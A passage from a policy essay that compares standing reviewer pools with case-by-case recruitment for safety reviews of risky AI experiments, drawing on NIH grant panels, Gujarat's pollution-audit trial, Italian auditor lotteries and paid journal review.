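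Up to three people, mostly permanent members, read each application first. They scored the importance and originality of the project, its methods, the researcher and their institution. The section rejected the weakest third to half of the applications without discussion. For each remaining application, the first readers presented their opinions, the whole section discussed it, and all members voted anonymously. An NIH institute then funded applications in order of their average score until its budget ran out, and departed from that order in fewer than 4% of cases.

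Temporary reviewers could vote, which gave them more formal power than the consultants who advise institutional review boards. They still had less influence than permanent members, although the two groups had similar scientific qualifications.

Applicants usually knew who most of the permanent members were. They could suggest a study section and generally got their first choice, though often only one or two sections suited their subject. A standing pool with several panels could give applicants a similar chance to seek sympathetic reviewers. A funder could avoid this by choosing the panel for each application.

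### Comparing applicants with equally many related reviewers

Li studied 93,558 applications for the R01, NIH's main grant for individual research projects. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting. Conflict-of-interest rules can miss this kind of tie. NIH's guidance covers close friends and recent collaborators, but two scientists who have never met may both want their small field to get more money.

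She measured an application's quality by the citations the proposed work later received. Looking only at papers from funded projects would have made the panels seem better than they were, because a grant helps a scientist produce papers. She therefore needed a measure that also worked for rejected applications.

R01 applicants often had to do so much preliminary work that they could publish it even if NIH turned them down. She therefore looked for papers that the applicant published within about a year of the review and that shared key words with the application's title. The grant would have had little time to affect these papers.

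The strict matching missed some relevant work. For a 1999 grant on the parasite *Toxoplasma*, it found only one of the three papers that acknowledged the grant. However, the results were nearly identical when she used papers from the year before the review, which the grant could not have influenced.

Another difficulty was that reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so an applicant with three related reviewers might do better than one with none simply because their work was better. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, two permanent members might have cited one applicant, while one permanent member and one temporary reviewer had cited another. Both applicants had two related reviewers, but the first applicant's reviewers were more influential.

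This comparison is fair only if permanent members did not tend to cite better applicants than temporary reviewers did. Among applicants cited by exactly one reviewer, 10,980 were cited by a permanent member and 7,049 by a temporary one. The overall distributions of quality in the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, which makes the assumption plausible, although a measure based on citations could miss differences that a panel would notice.

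### When to follow a biased expert

The study includes a model of a committee that takes advice from one reviewer. The committee can fund a project or choose an alternative worth U. Without advice, it would choose the alternative because the average project is worth less than U. The reviewer has better but imperfect information about the project's quality.

If the project is in the reviewer's own field, the reviewer gains an extra benefit B, which represents bias, whenever the committee funds it. The reviewer therefore recommends the project if its expected quality exceeds U − B, rather than the threshold of U that an unbiased reviewer would use.

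Suppose U is 10 and B is 2. The reviewer will recommend any related project with an expected worth above 8, including a project worth 9 that the committee would prefer to reject. The committee can't tell from the recommendation whether a project is worth 9 or 13. It does know about the bias, however, and should still follow the advice if the recommended projects are worth more than 10 on average.

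Suppose also that the projects' expected worth is spread evenly between 0 and 14. The average is 7, so without advice the committee would reject them all. The table shows what happens as the reviewer's bias increases, and when the advice stops being useful.

| Bias (B) | Reviewer recommends projects worth more than | Average worth of recommended projects | Committee's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
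| 0 | 10 | 12 | Follow the advice |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | Follow the advice |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | Either |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | Reject every project |

Once the bias exceeds 4, a recommendation is no longer enough to justify funding a project, so the committee ignores the reviewer's advice, which then carries no information. This also hurts excellent projects, because the reviewer cannot credibly show that one is worth 14.

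The example also shows how excluding biased experts can leave a funder worse off. An impartial reviewer who knew nothing about the subject could not improve on the committee's guess of 7, so the committee would fund nothing. With the biased expert in the second row, it funds six in every 14 projects and gains an average of one point on each over the alternative. An equally knowledgeable but impartial expert would be better still, with a gain of two points on four in every 14 projects, but a funder may not be able to find one.

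The reviewer in this model has no vote, so the committee receives both the reviewer's information and bias through the same advice. Li acknowledged in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that it was much harder to get all of an expert's information without their conflicts of interest.

### What related reviewers did for NIH

Researchers can separate bias from expertise in the data because the two have different effects. Bias improves a related applicant's chances whatever the quality of the application, while expertise helps strong applications and hurts weak ones because a knowledgeable reviewer is better at telling them apart.

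Li found that review panels were both better informed about related work and biased in its favor. With the total number of related reviewers held constant, each additional permanent one raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Nearly all of this advantage remained after she accounted for the panels' better information, and she attributes what remained to bias.

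Permanent members who had cited the applicant also made the panels more sensitive to quality. A one standard deviation increase in quality, equal to 51 citations, raised the chance of funding by 1.6 percentage points if one permanent member had cited the applicant, and by 0.7 points if one temporary reviewer had done so instead.

The pattern was clearer for new projects than for renewals of existing grants. An extra related permanent member raised the chances of funding for the best quarter of new applications by 1.9 percentage points and lowered them for the worst quarter by 0.8 points, though the second estimate is less certain. Reviewers apparently recognised poor work in their own fields as well as good work. The results for scientists who had never held an NIH grant were too imprecise to show whether they also benefited.

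To find the net effect, she estimated which applications NIH would have funded if the panels had treated applicants related to permanent members as unrelated. The outcome would have changed for about 2,500 applications, and the same number of grants would have produced about 3% fewer citations and 2.7% fewer papers. The experts' knowledge therefore helped NIH slightly more than their bias harmed it.

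That calculation leaves out some of the harm bias can do. In the American Economic Association's article, Li worried that a field that looks like a club may discourage students from minorities or rural institutions. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she made the related point that researchers who expect a panel to be biased against their field may put less effort into their work and applications. Neither effect would show up in a comparison of submitted applications.

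Other evidence suggests that the panels' scores are informative. *How Effective is Peer Review?* (Li, 2015) analyzed R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar records and institutions, a score one standard deviation better predicted 16% more citations and 15% more patents building on the research, so the panels were doing more than rewarding famous names. But the analysis covered only funded projects, so it could not show how many good proposals the panels had rejected.

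Expert reviewers are sometimes harsher on work close to their own. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, cite an experiment in which reviewers did not know who the applicants were and judged work closer to their own more harshly. They also analysed 1,450 ordinary evaluations of 725 biomedical applications, in which reviewers knew who the applicants were, and found that reviewers who considered themselves more expert again tended to be harsher.

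This could be consistent with Li's results, because close experts might notice more faults and still help their field's best projects win. Some may also see the applicant as a rival, which would make B negative in the model. A funder that recruited a virologist for the invented AI project could not assume the virologist would favour it.

### Limits for reviews of dangerous research

The NIH study did not compare standing panels with temporary ones, so it cannot show whether a panel of permanent members would do better than one recruited for a single case. Nobody randomly assigned applications to one or the other, and every section could draw on both kinds of reviewer. The study used permanent members' greater influence to see how a related reviewer affects a decision.

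Li also compared how the same applicants fared at different meetings. Each additional related reviewer, permanent or temporary, raised the chance of funding by about 0.6 percentage points. The study is therefore better evidence for choosing reviewers who know the subject than for keeping them on four-year terms.

Its measure of quality is also wrong for safety. Citations reflect a project's value to other scientists and do not measure the harm that a review prevented. A paper on how to turn an open-weight model into a virology assistant might attract many citations because its method works well. By this measure, approving the project would have been an excellent choice even if someone later used the method to make a weapon.

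Leniency may also do far more harm in a safety review. At NIH, a biased recommendation might mean a project worth 9 replaces an alternative worth 10. In the example with a bias of 2, a third of the recommended projects are borderline, worth between 8 and 10. Suppose one in 100 of these borderline projects caused harm equivalent to 1,000 points. The expected harm would be 10 points per borderline project, or about 3.3 points averaged over everything the reviewer recommended. The committee was gaining only one point per recommended project, so it would now do better to ignore the reviewer.

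This isn't a reason to exclude experts from a safety panel, because an impartial person who failed to recognise the danger could do even more damage. But it makes a second expert with different interests more valuable than in ordinary grant review. Li was also cautious about applying her results elsewhere. According to Kellogg Insight, she thought that in financial regulation the harm from bias might well outweigh the benefits of expertise, but said that nobody yet knew.

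The bias at NIH also came from reviewers' interest in their own fields, so the study does not measure the effect of applicants paying reviewers.

### Agreement, experience and turnover

Even a panel with the right expertise can be unfair if its decisions depend heavily on who happens to read an application. Reviewing experience seems to reduce this problem. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a study of 134,000 reviews from four funders, cites earlier research showing that people who rate many applications are stricter and more reliable than those who rate few. It also cites Seeber and colleagues' analysis of more than 50,000 applications to European Union schemes from 2014 to 2018, which found that reviewers' experience of earlier rounds of the same scheme "significantly reduces disagreement".

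These findings favour standing pools. If most of a panel is new each year, few members will know how the scheme applied its criteria last time, so their scores are likely to vary more. However, this is an inference from studies of reviewers' experience, and a funder could get some of the same benefit by inviting temporary reviewers back.

Agreement is also a limited goal. Panellists who have worked together for four years may agree because they have learned to apply the rules well, or because they have all stopped asking an important question.

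Training may make up for some of a newcomer's inexperience. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* describes a brief training programme after which inter-rater reliability rose from 0.61 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement between reviewers. Reviewers also spent longer on their reviews. NIH also suggested giving panels benchmark applications to guide their scoring. A funder of AI research could do this by asking new reviewers to judge two or three old cases before a live one.

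The same review of the evidence describes a comparison of two years of in-person panel meetings with two years of teleconferences. The scores and the level of agreement hardly differed. A funder that needs specialists from several countries could therefore probably save time by meeting remotely, if the connection is secure enough for the material.

Discussion of either kind changed the funding decision for around 10% of applications, compared with decisions based on the reviewers' original scores. That does not show whether the new decisions were better. But if only one reviewer has spotted a serious danger, averaging the written scores could hide it, while a meeting lets that reviewer try to persuade the others.

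### Applicants as one another's reviewers

The UK's AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to publicly funded supercomputers, has used distributed peer review for some of its decisions. Under this system, applicants review one another's applications, in place of a permanent panel or specially recruited experts.

This approach is attractive mainly because the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If 60 teams apply and each reviews five others, the organiser gets 300 reviews, or five for each application, without recruiting anyone. Applicants also have a strong reason to do the work, much as Stanford's researchers complete an ethics review because their grants depend on it. The group dissolves after the round, and the next round's applicants form a new one.

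Applicants may know little about the proposals they review, but their scores do not always look unusual as a result. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) reports a trial with proposals for telescope time, in which experts and people with little or no knowledge of the subject gave a similar spread of grades. Experts seemed to be slightly faster.

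This offers limited reassurance, because two groups can give the same proportion of high marks to different proposals. It is also worse for a non-expert to overlook a biological hazard than to misjudge a request for telescope time. The virology application might arrive in a round with no other virologist, and the organiser would then have to recruit one from outside.

Rivalry is also a problem, because one team's success leaves less computing time or money for the others. *Community review* examined funding rounds at JOGL, an open-science community, where 65% of reviewers had competing projects. These reviewers gave significantly lower scores than those who had not applied. They also knew less about the projects they scored, but expertise was only weakly related to scores, so rivalry is the more likely explanation.

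Differences between reviewers had only a limited effect on JOGL's final rankings. If everyone marks everyone else down by a similar amount, the best project can still come first. A safety reviewer instead decides whether an experiment is safe enough to run. If rivals exaggerated every danger, the organiser might block acceptable experiments. Reviewers could also be too lenient, because teams planning similar experiments would all benefit from a lax standard.

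Confidentiality is the most serious obstacle. With five reviews for each application, five other teams would read the virology group's plan, including its list of training data and its method for modifying the model. The organiser would have chosen these teams because they had applied, rather than by vetting them. Someone looking for dangerous methods could submit a plausible application just to read other people's.

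Confidentiality agreements would deter honest competitors from sharing what they read but would do little to stop a malicious applicant. Removing the hazardous details would protect the information, but reviewers might then be unable to judge the risk.

An organiser could still use distributed review for most applications if staff screened applications first, as NTI recommends, and sent any hazardous ones to vetted specialists who had not applied in that funding round.

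## An experiment in Gujarat on who picks and pays auditors

A two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the people under review choose and pay the reviewer, which the NIH study could not show. The trial involved industrial plants and the private auditors who measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors were far more honest when plants no longer chose or paid them and someone else checked their work. These auditors measured existing pollution rather than approving plans, but the state could close a plant based on their reports.

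### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

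The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But plants under the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer from this gap that auditors often skipped measurements. The board distrusted the reports so much that its own review of them was mostly a formality.

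### How the trial worked

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

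In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next most accurate quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average payment stayed the same.

Late that year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of the plants under the old rules. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The table compares the two systems at that point.

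| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of the same particles in that range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors reported compliance than repeat measurements found it, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and repeat measurements, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 standard deviations too low |

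The clustering of readings below the limit is the clearest sign that auditors invented readings, because a reading there makes a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants, though some auditors still understated pollution.

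To check whether the results arose because more honest firms had volunteered for the new system, Duflo and colleagues compared how the same firms reported under both sets of rules. Some firms worked under both at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules.

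### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Plants under the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the researchers' own centre, gives the overall fall as 28%.

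Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations, because a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to be punished severely even if its auditor reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

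The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants audited under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to keep the original figures, because those plants had a record of violations. Still, the evidence that auditors reported more honestly is stronger than the evidence that plants polluted less.

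### Why repeat business makes auditors lenient

Under the ordinary system, if an auditor finds and reports that a plant is releasing twice the legal amount of pollution, the plant can hire someone else the next year. Other plants may hear about the report and avoid the auditor too. An auditor who files a false report keeps the client and gains a reputation for leniency, which attracts new clients. The three-year limit on working for one plant did not solve this, because an auditor who had to leave one client could use that reputation to find another.

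Random assignment removes this reward because the plant has no say in where the auditor works next. Central payment stops the plant from withholding or reducing the fee to keep the auditor quiet. The fee also has to cover the cost of taking the measurements, or even an auditor with no wish to please anyone may skip them.

The plant can still offer a bribe, but repeat measurements make accepting one riskier, because the auditor may lose future work if the readings don't match. In the second year, an auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter also lost 17,500 rupees per audit, so a plant would have had to offer a larger bribe to make lying worthwhile.

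Once the board receives honest readings, a very dirty plant has to weigh the cost of cleaning up against the penalty the board is likely to impose. Similarly, randomly assigning reviewers can produce an honest review of an AI experiment, but applicants have little reason to change their plan if the funder never refuses a grant.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial cannot be used to separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and checking, because every plant under the new rules got all three. Testing each separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would do little alone. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it, and a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor if a central fund paid whomever it picked.

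Auditors under the new rules reported higher pollution from the start, before the researchers introduced pay for accuracy. Their readings rose by about another 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began, while readings under the old rules did not. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, apparently because they realised that someone might check there too. Neither comparison was randomised, but they suggest that checking and accuracy pay mattered, so an AI funder that copied only the random assignment should not expect an 80% improvement.

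### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the scheme, also had to agree and did not until 2015. Gujarat then began using software to assign auditors at random and charging plants a fixed fee. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required someone to double-check auditors' work.

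Four years later, officials were still not sending outside experts to repeat the auditors' measurements and were reading through the audit reports themselves instead, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funds evaluations and supported the trial, suggests that the reason may have been a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. It is unclear whether auditors stayed as honest without the repeat visits. Gujarat has since relied less on auditors for some pollution, because devices at many plants send live readings of particles.

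Pollution boards in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but had not adopted them by 2019. India's national Environment Audit Rules, which took effect in August 2025, create a register of certified auditors and assign them at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

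### Drawing lots for auditors in Italy

Italy provides a larger test of random assignment, although its auditors check town accounts and advise on budgets. Before a 2011 reform, local politicians chose them, and 57% of auditors got a second term. Officials now draw names from a regional list when an auditor's three-year term ends. Terms ended at different times, so researchers could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not.

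Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that reappointments fell to 1%. Towns' budget surpluses grew by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax. The reform seemed to have a larger effect where the last auditor chosen by politicians had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. This is more direct evidence than Gujarat's that the prospect of repeat business makes auditors lenient, though Vannutelli calls it only suggestive.

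In *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell. They think auditors had stopped helping towns hide their problems. In central and southern Italy, statistical signs of invented figures also became less common. Vannutelli and Barone's team agree that the draw broke ties between auditors and politicians but disagree about its effect on town finances. Vannutelli's comparison seems more reliable because she excluded regions that set their own fiscal rules, while Barone and colleagues used some of them as a comparison group.

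### Drawing lots for AI reviewers

In Gujarat, auditors under both systems came from the same certified pool. Certification did not keep them honest when plants could choose among them, and California's register of AI auditors could have the same problem.

Random assignment needs some kind of pool, because an organiser cannot draw lots until it has found several suitable people. For a confidential experiment, the organiser would also have to vet all the candidates before the draw, or vet the person chosen afterwards and risk having to draw again.

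#### Nothing to measure twice

Repeat measurements worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney or drain. Nobody can check the risk of a proposed experiment this way. If the funder approves the virology project and nothing goes wrong, the reviewer may have judged the danger correctly or been lucky. If the funder rejects it, nobody learns what would have happened.

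The funder could ask a second specialist to review the same plan independently, but a disagreement would not show which of them was wrong. Paying them to agree would discourage the unusual objections the funder most needs to hear.

Planted test cases might work better. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A funder could occasionally send reviewers a fake application with a serious flaw, such as a plan to store the model on a server any student could access. This would catch reviewers who were careless or approved everything, but it would take up scarce experts' time and test only for dangers the funder already understood.

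Repeat checks are much easier once a model exists. A second team could rerun the virology test or search the same monitoring records. Random assignment with back-checking therefore suits evaluations of finished models better than reviews of plans.

#### Too few names in the hat

Gujarat had more auditors willing to join the trial than it needed, and Italy's reform attracted almost 14,000 new ones. AI has far fewer evaluators. Assigning them at random from the whole field could send the virology plan to an expert on deception who knows no biology. The funder would then lose the benefit that Li found from related expertise at NIH. Vannutelli likewise found that Italy's reform worked better when the auditors had more expertise, so independence did not make up for a lack of knowledge.

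A funder could limit each draw to people with the right expertise, much as Italy requires auditors in larger towns to have more experience. It could also follow Italy in drawing three names, so that the next person can step in if the first declines or cannot serve. If the pool has six virologists and two have worked with the applicants, the funder could draw three of the other four and keep two of those three in reserve. If only one qualified virologist is free of conflicts, a random draw isn't possible, and the funder would have to rely on central payment and a second opinion from another field.

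Some reviewers would have a reason to please a company even if they were assigned at random. If a regulator assigned METR to review OpenAI by lot, OpenAI could still make METR's other work harder after a damaging report. The regulator would therefore have to guarantee the reviewer's access as well as choose and pay the reviewer.

Drawing new reviewers frequently also wastes what earlier ones have learned. A reviewer without METR's earlier experience of OpenAI might have spent much of the first two days of the Hugging Face investigation learning how OpenAI's systems worked. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly. For AI companies, a non-renewable three-year term would give reviewers time to learn the systems without having to please the company to keep the job. A university group with one experiment needs only one review,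 so its funder could draw a new reviewer each time.

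## How the two arrangements compare

None of the organisers in these cases tried both a standing pool and case-by-case recruitment on similar AI experiments, so nobody has directly measured which works better. The cases also differ in many other ways, as the table shows.

| Case | Stage of review | Source of reviewers | Selecting body | Payer | Power | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ethics review | Before funding | Standing committee | The review's organisers | Unclear | Can delay a grant; HAI decides | Overall results and a few cases |
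| NeurIPS in 2020 | Finished paper | Standing pool | Conference | Unclear | Advice; the conference decides | Overall results |
| ARC Evals' committee | Risky decisions and activities | Standing committee | ARC Evals | Unclear | Advice and public criticism | None known |
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Models in development | Standing pool | OpenAI | OpenAI | Advice | OpenAI decides |
| EU scientific panel | Existing models | Standing pool | European Commission | Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | Formal warnings; AI Office decides | Members' names and interests |
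| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Finished report | Recruited, though METR often returns | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | No rule; METR takes no fee | Public criticism | Reviews, some redacted |
| Hugging Face investigation | After the attack | Recruited | OpenAI | No fee, but free model credits | Findings only | Redacted report |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Training and internal use | Recruited separately | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee; others unclear | No known veto | Reports, after redaction requests |
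| Institutional review boards | Before the study | Standing committee with consultants | Institution | Institution, or a commercial board's client | Can reject a study | Reasons go to the researcher |
| HHS panels on studies of children | Before the study | Recruited | HHS | Unclear | Advice; HHS decides | Protocol, names and opinions |
| US body for high-risk biology (planned) | Before funding | Standing committee | Funding agencies | Unclear | Advice; the agency decides | Annual report |
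| NIH study sections | Before funding | Standing members and temporary reviewers | NIH | NIH | Scores that NIH nearly always follows | Feedback to applicants |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Plants in operation | Certified pool, drawn at random | Researchers running the trial | Central fund | Evidence for the regulator | Reports go to the regulator |

Making reviewers a standing body does not in itself give them more power or independence. Institutional review boards (IRBs) and the ARC Evals committee are both standing bodies, but only the boards can stop a study. OpenAI chose both the members of its standing network and the people recruited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. If two of these reviews turned out differently, the cause could easily be the reviewers' power or who chose them, rather than whether they were permanent.

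### Expertise

An organiser who recruits case by case can look for the expertise each application needs, while a pool is limited to the people already in it. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, describes this limit at the biology journal he edits. Since March 2025 the journal has sent most new papers to reviewers who signed contracts in advance. For a few papers, no contracted reviewer had the right expertise, and the journal had to recruit in the ordinary way. A pool for AI experiments would probably have more gaps, because an application could involve anything from virology to power grids.

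An organiser can recruit the right specialist only after recognising which expertise the case needs. The IRB that reviewed the crib cameras saw that it needed a privacy lawyer, and Stanford's panel saw that the safeguards on a toxicity tool were weak. Both cases support having some permanent members who know enough to ask for help. None of the cases shows whether pool members or recruits notice more dangers. Li's NIH study supports choosing reviewers who know the subject, but it did not test whether they should be permanent.

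### Conflicts of interest

Even with a pool, staff have to check each reviewer for conflicts with each application, and they can't rely on reviewers to report them all. *Frequency and Type of Conflicts of Interest in the Peer Review* (2016) examined 282 biomedical grant applications. Staff who searched reviewers' CVs and the application documents found 65% of the conflicts, and reviewers reported only 35%. NIH asks reviewers to certify their conflicts both before and after the meeting, which could catch a connection that a reviewer notices only during the discussion.

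Case-by-case recruitment may favour reviewers with conflicts of interest. In *Peer reviewers' dilemmas*, an interview study of grant review in the medical humanities and social sciences, some reviewers said they were more likely to accept if they knew the applicant's work or thought the project could help their own research. One had been ready to accept because they knew the applicant. An organiser who takes the first willing expert could therefore end up with a conflicted reviewer more often than one who chose at random from the field.

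The weakness of a pool is different, since its members may become lenient to keep their places. This risk depends mostly on who decides whether they get more work. The cases from Gujarat and Italy are good evidence that auditors become lenient when the people they audit can rehire them, but neither shows that reviewers become lenient when an independent funder picks them from a pool.

### Speed

The evidence for pools is strongest on speed. Biology Open pays its contracted reviewers £220 per paper, but only if they deliver a good review on time. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that in 2025 the average time to a first decision was 5.5 working days under this system and 37.7 under conventional review. Editors gave low scores to fewer of the paid reviews, and the journal accepted a similar share of papers under both systems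 (59% and 61%).

The pool explains only part of the improvement, because the journal introduced contracts, fees and strict deadlines at the same time. The comparison was also not randomised. Some papers went to conventional reviewers because the pool had no suitable expert, and suitable reviewers for those papers may have been hard to find under any system.

Two other projects show how much the acceptance rate depends on whom an organiser asks. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes of a scientist-designed peer-review model*, by McGargill, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a project that recruited reviewers for papers in immunology and cancer biology. *The CTSA External Reviewer Exchange Consortium (CEREC)*, by Schneider, Bagaporo and colleagues (2019), describes nine US medical research centres that find reviewers for one another's grant applications. The table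 compares acceptance rates in these projects and at Biology Open.

| Project | People invited | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Biology Open (Research Information) | Contracted reviewers | 67% |
| Biology Open (Research Information) | Conventional reviewers | 23% |
| Discovery Stack (McGargill and colleagues) | People already enrolled in the project | 59% |
| Discovery Stack (McGargill and colleagues) | New people who also heard from someone in their network | 53% |
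| Discovery Stack (McGargill and colleagues) | New people with no such contact | 8.6% |
| Reviewer exchange (Schneider and colleagues) | Researchers at the other centres | About a third |

Approaching people personally worked almost as well as enrolling them in advance. But an organiser who recruits safety reviewers through friends of friends will tend to find people connected to one another, and perhaps to the applicant.

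Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers are getting harder to recruit. *Recruitment of reviewers is becoming harder at some journals* (Fox, Albert and Vines, 2017) examines six journals in ecology and evolution, where the average share of invitations that led to a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. However, *It is becoming increasingly difficult to find reviewers* reports that another journal needed a fairly steady three to four invitations per submission from 2014 to 2021. The people it invited replied in about two days on average.

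Finding reviewers is only part of the delay. McGargill and colleagues needed about two weeks to find three reviewers for a paper's scientific quality. Each reviewer took 18 days on average, but the full set of reviews took 35 days to arrive, usually because one reviewer was late. McGargill and colleagues recommend confirming four reviewers at the start or having alternates ready. Backup reviewers matter even more for the virology application, because the AI tester can't fill in for a late virologist.

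Other procedures can cancel out the time a standing pool saves. The FDA's standing committee needs at least eight weeks before it can meet on a study of children, mainly because of public notice and paperwork. But OpenAI had its Hugging Face investigators working within weeks of the attack because it already knew METR. None of the cases shows how long it takes to recruit reviewers for an AI experiment that has not yet started. It would probably take longer than it does for a journal, because the organiser would also have to vet reviewers for security.

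### Consistency

The best evidence that a pool would be more consistent comes from European grant schemes, where reviewers with experience of earlier rounds disagreed less. But those reviewers were judging scientific merit, and no case compares how consistently pool members and recruits judge danger.

Separate recruitment can also leave reviewers with unequal evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors for this. A funder could avoid the problem by giving every recruit the same contract, questions and minimum set of documents.

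A pool would need common methods too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) warns that without technical standards, assessors of advanced AI can design their studies inconsistently. Two members of the same pool could disagree about the virology model because one tested it for an hour and the other for a week.

### Confidentiality

With a pool, the funder needs to tell only a few people about each case, all of them already bound by confidentiality agreements. Every invitation sent during case-by-case recruitment reveals something about the case. An expert in a small field could infer who is applying, and roughly what they plan to do, even from "we need a virologist to review a language model."

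An organiser can reduce this problem by revealing details in stages. A funder could describe the field and the amount of work first, check for conflicts of interest next, and send the plan only after the reviewer has signed an agreement.

A pool creates a different risk, because its members see many dangerous plans over several years and become more attractive targets for anyone who wants those plans. None of the cases includes a comparison of leaks under the two arrangements, so the argument for a pool on this point is based on the number of people who need to know about each application.

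### Workload and cost

Setting up a pool costs money before the first review. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers* (2025) puts the cost of Biology Open's original six-month trial, which had 80 reviewers and 20 papers, at £50,000 to £60,000, or £2,500 to £3,000 per paper. Reviewers received £16,820 of this and lawyers £5,815 for preparing contracts. Most of the rest paid for staff and a computer system, and some of these costs would not recur.

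The trial also tested two ways of paying reviewers. Some received a retainer of £600 a quarter to review up to three papers, and others received £220 per paper. The retainer is cheaper for the funder only if the reviewer completes all three, because three separate reviews cost £660 and two cost £440. Dangerous AI experiments may come up for review irregularly, so a funder would probably save money by paying per case. A retainer might still be worthwhile for a scarce expert who would otherwise be busy when a case arrived.

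Case-by-case recruitment gives staff more of the work than a standing pool does. *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review* (Schroter, Groves and Højgaard, 2010) found that 16 of 28 research funders considered declined review requests a frequent problem. Screening out harmless applications reduces the work under either arrangement.

Reviewers may also use AI systems for some of their reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. Someone still has to check the results, so a funder should not assume that AI will make a much smaller pool sufficient.

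### The virology application in numbers

The virology funder needs one reviewer each in virology, AI testing and information security. The calculations below show how the pool's size, recruitment delays and the number of cases affect the funder's choice between a standing pool and case-by-case recruitment. All the inputs are invented.

#### Filling three seats from a pool

Suppose each pool member has a 0.6 probability of being free of conflicts and a 0.7 probability of being available. If these are independent, the member can serve with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and cannot with probability 0.58. With *n* people in a field, the probability that none of them can serve is 0.58ⁿ. The probability of filling all three seats is therefore:

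(1 − 0.58ⁿ)³

With eight people per field, the funder has a 98.7% chance of filling each seat and about a 96% chance of filling all three. With three people per field, or nine experts in total, those chances fall to 80.5% and about 52%.

The availability figure is slightly optimistic compared with the acceptance rates of 59% and 67% among people who had already joined a project. The conflict figure is much more pessimistic than the evidence from ordinary grants. In the study of 282 applications, only about 2% of a panel's reviewers had a conflict with the average application, although the organisers had already avoided inviting anyone named in an application. A small field with close ties to a few AI companies could have far more conflicts, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

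#### When reviewers share a funder

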